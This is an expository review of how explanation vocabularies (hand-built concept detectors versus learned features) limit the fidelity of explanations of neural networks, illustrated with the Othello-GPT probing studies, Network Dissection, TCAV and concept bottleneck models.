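# Hand-built detectors and learned features as inputs for explaining model behaviour

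## What are the inputs of an explanation?

Explaining a machine-learning model's behaviour means describing it in terms that a person can follow. These terms are variables, which are quantities that someone can compute from the model's input or its internal state. An explanation of an image classifier might use whether the picture contains a bed, and an explanation of a chess program might use whether the opponent can capture a queen. The full set of variables available to an explanation is its vocabulary. People write some vocabularies in advance, and algorithms find others without any labels. In both cases, the vocabulary limits the explanation before anyone has fitted or checked it.

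Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a typical case, the chess network of a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. The network takes the current position and the seven before it as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, which mostly record where each type of piece stands. It then passes this input through twenty layers with 16,384 activations each. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every move and a "value", which is an estimate of how the game will end.

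Nobody can follow 16,384 neuron activations at once. Looking at them one by one doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The raw input is little better, because single pixels or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) may be too fine-grained for any higher-level understanding, as Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) remark in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Explanations therefore use variables at an intermediate level of detail.

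Many inputs of an explanation are concepts. Here, a concept is a property that people can name and recognise, such as "passed pawn" or "refuses the request". Other researchers use the word more loosely. McGrath and colleagues count any user-defined function of the chess position as a concept, and Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information, even one with no natural human description.

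A hand-built detector is a variable that people specify in advance, as a written rule, a labelled dataset or a classifier trained on such a dataset. One of the rules in the AlphaZero study returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written scoring function.

Two further tools connect concepts to a network. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a concept from activations. McGrath and colleagues trained one for every concept at every layer, using up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on held-out positions. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to approximate a complex one. In the same study, a surrogate for AlphaZero's value was a weighted sum of the differences between the players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, compressed to the range −1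 to 1. Late in training, its weights came close to the piece values given in chess books.

### One form for many explanations

Write f(x) for the behaviour to be explained on input x: a class score, say, or AlphaZero's value. Write φ(x) for the list of variables computed for that input. The explanation is then a function g, simple enough to read, such that

g(φ(x)) ≈ f(x).

Fidelity is how closely the two sides agree. In the chess example, φ(x) is the five differences in piece counts, and g takes their weighted sum and squeezes the result.

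*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method of this form that explains single predictions of any classifier. LIME separates the features that the model uses from the "interpretable representation" in which a person reads the explanation. This representation is a row of ones and zeros marking which words are present in a text, or which patches of similar pixels in an image are visible and which are greyed out. *LIMEtree* (2020), a later variant, defines an explicit map from the original image to this row, in which the unaltered image becomes all ones. LIME hides random subsets of words or patches, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a weighted sum with only a few non-zero weights, counting samples near the original more heavily. The resulting g approximates f only near the original input.

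The method can be revealing when the vocabulary suits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But this classifier worked on single words, so a vocabulary of words was bound to fit it well, and we can't count on such a good fit with most modern networks.

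An explanation's variables and the formula that uses them both have to be intelligible. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, write that a user can simulate the model if they can predict the concepts from the input and the output from the concepts. If nobody can recognise a variable in an input, users can't make the first prediction, even if the formula is short.

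### Where the variables come from

Some variables can be computed from the input alone, such as whether a chess player has the bishop pair, while others require the activations and describe what the network has computed by some layer. The form g(φ(x)) covers both, because activations are also functions of the input. A variable computed from the input alone may track the output well and still correspond to nothing inside the model. A probe uses the activations but finds only a correlation, and McGrath and colleagues warn that the network may represent some other quantity that is merely correlated with the concept. Testing whether the model uses a quantity requires an intervention that deliberately changes it.

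Inputs also differ in who chose the variable. For a hand-built detector, someone names the variable first, then writes a rule or gathers labelled examples. For a learned feature, an algorithm finds the variable without concept labels, and people usually name it afterwards. Kerrigan and colleagues explored a classifier of news articles that represents each token by 768 activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses those activations using a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 6,144 features, with 8 active at once. One feature responded to sports statistics. Nobody had specified this variable in advance, and the researchers recognised it by reading the passages on which it was active.

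The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | People specify it in advance | An algorithm finds it without concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the input | The bishop-pair rule; the presence of a word | The image patches that a segmentation algorithm outlines for LIME |
| Computed from activations | A probe trained on labelled chess positions | The 6,144 features of the news classifier |

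### The ceiling on fidelity

Fix the vocabulary φ and let g be anything at all, however complicated. How well can it do?

Take all inputs that share the same values of φ, and let m(φ) be the average of f over that group. The error of any explanation then splits into two parts:

f − g(φ) = (f − m(φ)) + (m(φ) − g(φ)).

Square this and average over inputs. The cross term vanishes, because within each group the second bracket is constant while the first averages to zero. What remains is

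E[(f − g(φ))²] = E[Var(f | φ)] + E[(m(φ) − g(φ))²].

The first term on the right is the average variance of f within the groups, and g does not appear in it. The other term is never negative, and it is zero when g equals m. So no explanation in this vocabulary can have a mean squared error below E[Var(f | φ)]. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of f, which gives the ceiling

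R² ≤ 1 − E[Var(f | φ)] / Var(f).

Any formula that uses only piece counts makes the same prediction for two chess positions with identical counts. If AlphaZero assigns those positions different values, no choice of weights in the formula can account for the difference.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines the "model completeness error" as the smallest root-mean-square error with which any function of the concepts recovers the model's output. For a single numerical output, the square of this error equals E[Var(f | φ)], by the derivation above.

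A toy example gives a feel for the numbers. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and consider two behaviours:

| A | B | 2A + B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Let A and B be independent fair bits. Each has variance 1/4, so 2A + B has variance 4 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/4. If the vocabulary lists only A, B still contributes variance 1/4 once A is known, so the ceiling on the share of variance explained is 1 − (1/4)/(5/4) = 0.8. The formula 2A + 1/2 reaches it. If the vocabulary listed only B, the ceiling would be 0.2.

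The result is much worse for A XOR B. The output has variance 1/4, and knowing A leaves it a fair coin flip with the same variance. A therefore explains none of the variance, so the ceiling is 0 even though the list includes one of the behaviour's two inputs.

Adding concepts to a list may not help until the list is complete. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) motivates its "completeness score" with the XOR of m independent fair bits. The score is the best accuracy above chance achievable from the concepts alone, divided by the model's own accuracy above chance. It is 1 when all m bits are listed and 0 when even one is missing, the same as for an empty list.

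For yes/no predictions, the ceiling can also be expressed as an accuracy. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a closed formula for the case of one yes/no concept, which amounts to guessing the model's more common answer separately for inputs with and without the concept. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain the concept, and that the model answers yes on 90% of those and on 20% of the rest. The best guesses are then right on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 83% of inputs. Always guessing no would be right on 59%, so quoting the 83% alone can overstate how much the concept helps.

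The ceiling depends on the vocabulary, the behaviour and the distribution of inputs. If B equals A nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the ceiling for explaining 2A + B by A alone rises from 0.8 to about 0.96, although the behaviour is the same and B is still missing from the vocabulary. The best weight on A rises from 2 to 2.8 because A now also accounts for part of B's effect. That explanation would do badly on inputs where A and B differ.

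### Information in a form that g cannot use

If the vocabulary contains both A and B, it determines A XOR B completely, so the within-group variance is zero and the ceiling on R² is 1. Yet the best explanation of the form w₁A + w₂B + c has an R² of 0. A and B are independent of each other and each is uncorrelated with the output, so the best weights are both zero and the best formula is the constant 1/2.

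The failure is in the second term of the decomposition, E[(m(φ) − g(φ))²], which measures how far the permitted g falls short of the best one. With only A listed, the whole error of 1/4 is in the first term; with A and B listed and g linear, it is all in the second. R² is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the inputs lack information or g can't use the information they contain. Missing information requires another variable. If the information is there but unusable, the remedy is either a richer g, such as a decision tree that splits on A and then on B, or a recoded input, such as the single variable "A differs from B" with a weight of 1, and in this example either one gives a perfect explanation.

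Ribeiro and colleagues were aware of both problems in LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a record of which patches are visible cannot explain the label, because it leaves out tone. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input being explained, a weighted sum may not be faithful to the model, whatever the patches contain.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea of usable form into a general theory. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In the standard sense of information theory it contains as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. To a reader who cannot break the cipher it is worth next to nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable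 information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the smallest average surprise (negative log-probability) that any predictor in V can achieve on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest with X in view. If V contains every predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed size, it is the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y. Processing a signal can never add to its ordinary information, but it can add to the usable kind, and decryption does just that. So does recoding A and B as "A differs from B". As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a highly non-linear encoding may hold much information in total and little that a given predictor can use.

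In real networks it can be hard to tell which limit applies. McGrath and colleagues found that probes for threats and for material imbalance scored highest at an early layer of the trained AlphaZero network and much lower at later ones. The network may discard the information after using it, or re-encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect; the scores fit either explanation. They also describe a hypothetical case in which the probe alone limits the score. The activations mark the square of any queen open to capture, but a probe restricted to few non-zero weights would cover only the squares where queens are most often captured. It would score below 1 even though the activations contained every case.

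Fitting a more flexible g can help show whether the inputs lack information. If fidelity rises, the information was there. If it doesn't, the information is more likely to be missing, though the flexible g may simply have failed to extract it. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) infer that a model is probably relying on something outside the listed concepts when its output cannot be recovered from them. The strength of that inference depends on how good the attempt at recovery was. Kůr and colleagues tried to recover the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from concepts learned by five methods. Prediction functions newly fitted to the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, compared with decoding the concepts and feeding the result to the network's own final stage. Most of the error in that experiment therefore seems to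 come from information that the concepts had lost.

Recoding can also turn an explanation into a restatement. "A differs from B" explains A XOR B perfectly because the two mean the same thing. Recoding moves the complexity from g, where a reader could see it, into φ. This can be worthwhile when people already understand the new variable. For example, "the queen can be captured" combines the positions of many pieces with the rules for how they move, and a chess player recognizes it at a glance.

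## How much can a change of variables alter the explanation of one model?

In 2022, researchers reported that a small network trained on the board game Othello stored the board in a non-linear form. The next year, a second group read the board out of the same trained network linearly, with slightly higher accuracy. The results differed because the two groups were looking for different variables. Researchers have continued to study this network, so it is an unusually well-documented example of how much the choice of variables can change the explanation of one model.

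Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. A single move can therefore change the colour of discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

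In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue such games. It is an eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 512 activations per layer for each move so far. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares with no description of the board, colours or rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

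### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues tested whether the network tracked a board it was never shown. For each of the 64 squares, they trained probes to predict from one layer's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the largest sum. Their non-linear probe added a layer of hidden units between the activations and these sums. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of the activations if it is positive and zero otherwise.

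The linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, while the best non-linear probes were wrong about 1.7%. The same kind of non-linear probe was wrong about a quarter of squares when its input came from a network with random weights, so its accuracy on the trained network could not have come only from working out the board itself from some record of the moves. When the researchers altered the trained network's activations until the non-linear probe's output was a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

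This counted against the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption that networks store concepts as directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum of activations is enough to read them. At the time, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the 2022 study, thought the non-linearity was genuine.

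### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda's 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, records that disagreement and largely settled it. While looking at single neurons, Nanda found that neuron 1393 in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so these seemingly unrelated conditions are the same relative to the player about to move, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2.

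Nanda therefore replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player to move, and linear probes began to work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then ran the comparison layer by layer. These are some of their accuracies, in percent, with the points in the network numbered from 0 to 7:

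| Labels and probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty: linear | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Black, white, empty: non-linear | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Mine, yours, empty: linear | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the simpler probe beats the more flexible one at every layer. The accuracy of linear probes on the old labels varies a little between studies. Li and colleagues' probes scored 77 to 80%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model and got about 75% at every layer with the old labels, and 90.8% rising to 99.5% with the new ones.

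### Why the old labels failed

Let M be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let T be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let C be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

C = M × T.

The product M × T is the XOR of the previous section, written with ±1 in place of 0 and 1, so no weighted sum of M and T predicts colour better than chance if their four combinations are equally common. A non-linear probe can compute the product, because M × T = |M + T| − 1 and two hidden units of the kind Li and colleagues used are enough to compute the absolute value. Nanda conjectured that their probe had learned something like this, and a simple check supports the idea. A linear probe trained only on odd-numbered moves was nearly perfect, as was one trained only on even-numbered moves. T is constant within each set, so colour and ownership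 are the same variable there.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out each set of labels from the other. The two sets therefore carry the same information and allow the same maximum fidelity, and only the complexity of the formula differs.

But if the linear probes could learn nothing about colour, why did they get as much as 75%? Some arithmetic accounts for nearly all of it. After t moves there are 4 + t discs on the board. Averaged over moves 1 to 59, that makes 34 discs on 64 squares, so about 47% of squares are empty and 53% are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would score

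0.47 + 0.53 / 2 ≈ 0.73.

Garg (2026) measured almost the same share of empty squares in *How High Is 0.6?*, where always answering "empty" was right 46% of the time. The last two points or so may come from squares where one colour is more common at a given stage of the game.

Empty squares are easy to recognise. A filled square stays filled, so whether a square is empty depends only on whether its name has appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe already distinguished empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves. Even a network with random weights preserves some record of the moves, which would explain why Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71 to 73% on such a network.

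Garg's main test compares each probe's accuracy with a "floor", the accuracy a classifier reaches from simple facts about the input without looking at the network. For Othello, these facts include which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not whether the disc has since been flipped. A classifier using only these facts labels squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for those labels scored 74% in the same test, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels use "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

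The symmetry of the game may also explain why a network trained on this task might use the relative labels. Swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so one set of computations can serve both players. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that draw only on every second move, and so on only one player's moves, and Hazineh and colleagues found the same in their own model. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found in *MetaOthello* that linear probes for the relative labels also worked on networks trained on variants of Othello, including one where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour.

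### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board that the probes find, Nanda and colleagues repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues with 1,000 test cases. Each case pairs a partial game with a target board that differs from the real one on one square. They edited the activations to represent the target board, then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on that board. They counted the legal moves missing from the list and the illegal moves on it.

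With no edit, the average was 2.72 errors. Li and colleagues' non-linear edit, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe outputs the desired answer, reduced this to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues' linear edit, which adds the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, reduced it to 0.10. When the task was to erase a disc, the average was 0.02 errors with the linear edit and 0.11 with the non-linear one.

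So the network does use what the linear probes find. But the edits hardly favour one description of a disc's colour over the other, since 0.10 and 0.12 are practically the same. Changing a black disc to white without changing whose move it is also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both methods probably make much the same change to the activations. The 2022 study's intervention was sound and its probe had found something real, but neither fact showed that black and white gave the simplest description available.

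Nanda and colleagues also tried as a variable whether the latest move had turned over the disc on a given square. A person describing a position would be less likely to list this. A linear probe detected flipped discs with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of up to 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc left 0.49 errors, against 1.69 with no edit. The researchers called the encoding unexpected. A program that updated the board move by move would need such a variable, but a transformer can't loop through the game that way.

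The board does not explain everything the network does. If the network predicted moves only by first working out the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. A cruder rule may work well enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. The board still has some influence at that stage, because edits after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

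Hazineh and colleagues used a different editing method and found that it worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no effect on the predicted moves, although the linear probes were most accurate there. They also trained single-layer networks, where a linear probe could read much of the board but editing the board representation did not steer the moves. A linear probe can evidently read a variable accurately even when the model does not use it to choose moves.

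The findings above all concern networks trained on random games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues about a version trained on championship games. That network would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues worked with the network trained on random games. They trained linear probes on a different kind of variable, namely whether a move breaks the rules and, if so, which rule. The probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves, which a list of what is on each of the 64 squares would not have revealed on its own.

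### Neurons as rules about the board

With the right variables, one can try to explain the network's parts as well as its memory. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron as a surrogate. The inputs were 320 yes/no variables chosen by hand: whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last move had used, and which discs it had flipped. Each prediction of a neuron's activation used at most four yes/no tests.

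Neuron 1393 shows how the choice of labels changes such a tree. Nanda read it as a detector for "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (with rows counted from zero), which is one way for a move on C0 to be legal. With these relative labels, the tree needs three tests. With absolute labels, black and white, it would first have to test whose turn it is and then make three tests on either branch. If the inputs didn't include whose turn it is, no tree could reproduce the detector, because the same coloured board would require a high activation on one player's turn and a low one on the other's. With two of the opponent's discs in the line, the relative labels need four tests, the most the tree allows, while the absolute labels need five.

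In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%). They did better than sparse linear formulas given the same variables. They did about as well with the board read from the network's activations as with the true board.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-fitted neurons with the outputs of their trees, across whole layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, sharply reduced its performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserved most of what these neurons contribute to the task.

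Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether each rule was specific. For each playable square, they picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They then switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one of the patterns. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 where only that pattern made it legal (the targeted cases) and by 0.031 where only the other pattern did (the controls). The contrast was clearer for severe drops outside the central 4-by-4 block, where the probability fell below 1% of its original level in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls. But it fell below a tenth of its original level in only 34% of the targeted cases, so other parts of the network must be contributing to the same predictions, as the researchers acknowledge.

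Some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may follow rules that are too long for the trees. A rule that checks for an empty square, three opposing discs and a disc of one's own already has five conditions. Other neurons may respond to continuous quantities, or work only in groups, so that no rule for a single neuron would make sense. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow rules of this form. So some of the trees are probably too small, and others may lack a variable they need.

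### The same directions, written with fewer numbers

By 2023, then, the board was a set of 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have parts in common. Their probe learns a vector r for each square s and a vector f for each state c ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). A linear map turns the activations h into a matrix B(h), and the score for state c on square s is

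score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B(h) f_c.

Because B(h) is linear in h, each score is still a weighted sum of the activations. The probe is an ordinary linear probe whose 192 directions must be built from shared parts. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, it reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for a probe with separate directions.

To test whether this revealed structure or whether any compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues compared their probe with a standard low-rank approximation of the 192 directions, which reached only 85% with the same number of parameters. The learned square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its true neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in control probes trained on random encodings or random boards. Edits based on the new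 probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and states separately and multiplies them together. If each square gets 64 numbers instead of 52, the new form is just the old probe rewritten. Both are linear descriptions of the same activations, both are about 99% accurate, and both work well for editing. The new form is more compact and shows how the squares are related, but its accuracy is no reason to think that the network is organised that way.

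### Linear in which variables?

Othello-GPT represents ownership linearly and colour non-linearly. Both were true in 2022, so saying that the network turned out to be linear after all leaves out half of the claim. Nanda and colleagues offer a comparison from physics. Suppose that a model has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two bodies. This can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

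Whether a network represents a particular variable linearly is still an empirical question. Every direction in activation space linearly represents something, if only its own weighted sum of activations, so the claim that a network is linear in some variables or other is empty. But "mine" and "yours" are defined by the rules of the game, without reference to the activations, and the directions for them passed tests they could have failed. In one such test, Singh and colleagues checked whether the network keeps another linear copy of the board by removing the probe's directions from the activations at layer 5 and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes.

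A linear probe's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because it rules out only the labels that someone tried. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) gives an example from a transformer that solves Sudoku. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above 80%, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Editing the directions these probes found, as though a digit were already in a cell's row, column and box, changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases.

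In Sudoku, unlike in Othello, the two vocabularies are not interchangeable, because you cannot always work out which cell holds which digit from the digits that each row, column and box contains. A more flexible probe might recover the missing digits. Or the network may not fully store them, since the digits that can go in an empty cell depend only on what its row, column and box already contain.

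## How do hand-built detectors explain a model?

An Othello square is mine, yours or empty, so the researchers who studied Othello-GPT could specify the possible board states in advance. Nobody has a complete list of concepts for photographs, X-rays or chess strategy, so people have to guess which concepts might matter and then test those guesses on the model. Three widely used methods do this, and they support claims of different strength. Network Dissection finds neurons that respond to a concept. TCAV measures whether a class score rises when the activations move towards a concept. A concept bottleneck model is trained to predict the concepts first and compute its answer from them alone.

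### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied convolutional networks, image classifiers in which each unit responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Each unit therefore produces a coarse map of activations, with one number for each part of the image. They named each unit by comparing its map with labelled regions of the same image.

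The labels come from Broden, a collection that the researchers merged from five existing datasets. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The comparison between a unit and a concept has four steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
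2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region M where it exceeds the threshold.
3. Compare M with L, the region that carries the concept's label, by computing their "intersection over union" across all images with labels of that category: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
4. Count the unit as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

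The cut-off is lenient. When M and L are the same size, they pass if at least about 8% of each overlaps the other. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. The score also depends on size. If M covers 0.5% of the pixels and L covers 20%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the unit fails even if it responds only to that concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

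Network Dissection checked its labels against human judgement using AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For units with a recognisable pattern in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones, because the colours and textures in Broden, the method's labelled image dataset, matched few of the patterns there. Some of the method's labels differed from people's but were still reasonable, such as "chequered" for a unit that people called a window detector.

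Bau and colleagues tested whether almost any direction in activation space would match some concept, given more than a thousand to choose from. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the original units were not interchangeable with arbitrary mixtures.

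Matching a unit to a concept reveals little about what the unit does for the network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that the method doesn't establish whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept. The paper also notes that only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit. The network may lack the others or spread them over several units. A unit's name also depends on the labelled dataset, Broden, because a unit that responds to something outside Broden's list of concepts will score poorly.

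### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An analyst can choose a concept after the network has finished training, and TCAV looks for a matching direction across many neurons instead of a single matching unit.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept direction v.

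Write a(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and h for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is its derivative along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

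A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score on 90% of zebra images. The score uses only the sign of the derivative, so it measures how consistent the effect is, not how large. If everything after the chosen layer were linear, the derivative would be the same for every image, and even a negligible effect would produce a score of 0 or 1.

Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the direction many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5 over these runs. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed.

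Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Some findings were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. They needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to find that arms mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

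Such results are hard to check because nobody knows what the network really relies on. To create a case where they could find out, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do worse than one that had relied on the objects. The TCAV scores for the caption and object concepts closely followed these results. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The participants correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

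TCAV also helped explain a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This plausibly explains why the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1, but TCAV provided no way to make that correction.

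A derivative describes only the effect of a small change, so a high score doesn't show whether the prediction needs the concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test this by erasing concepts from the activations. Each of their explanations is a minimal set of concepts, either one that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased or one whose erasure changes it. For some ship pictures, keeping "harbour" alone preserved the prediction. For others, they had to erase both "bay" and "countryside" to change it, so testing one concept at a time would have missed the dependence. But they report that a single prediction can have hundreds or thousands of such explanations.

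### Building the concepts into the model

Network Dissection and TCAV examine an already trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck model is a separate network built around a list of concepts. For a knee X-ray, it might first estimate bone spur size and joint space narrowing, then compute the severity of arthritis from those estimates. In the notation used earlier, φ(x) is the list of estimates and the model's answer is g(φ(x)). The explanation therefore has perfect fidelity by design, although g may still be hard to read and the estimates may not measure the concepts they are named after.

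Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into models of this kind by resizing one layer to have one activation per concept. They trained these models in three ways. An independent model learns to predict the concepts from images and, separately, the answer from the true concept labels. A sequential model first learns to predict the concepts, then learns to predict the answer from those predictions. A joint model learns both together, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a weight the designer chooses.

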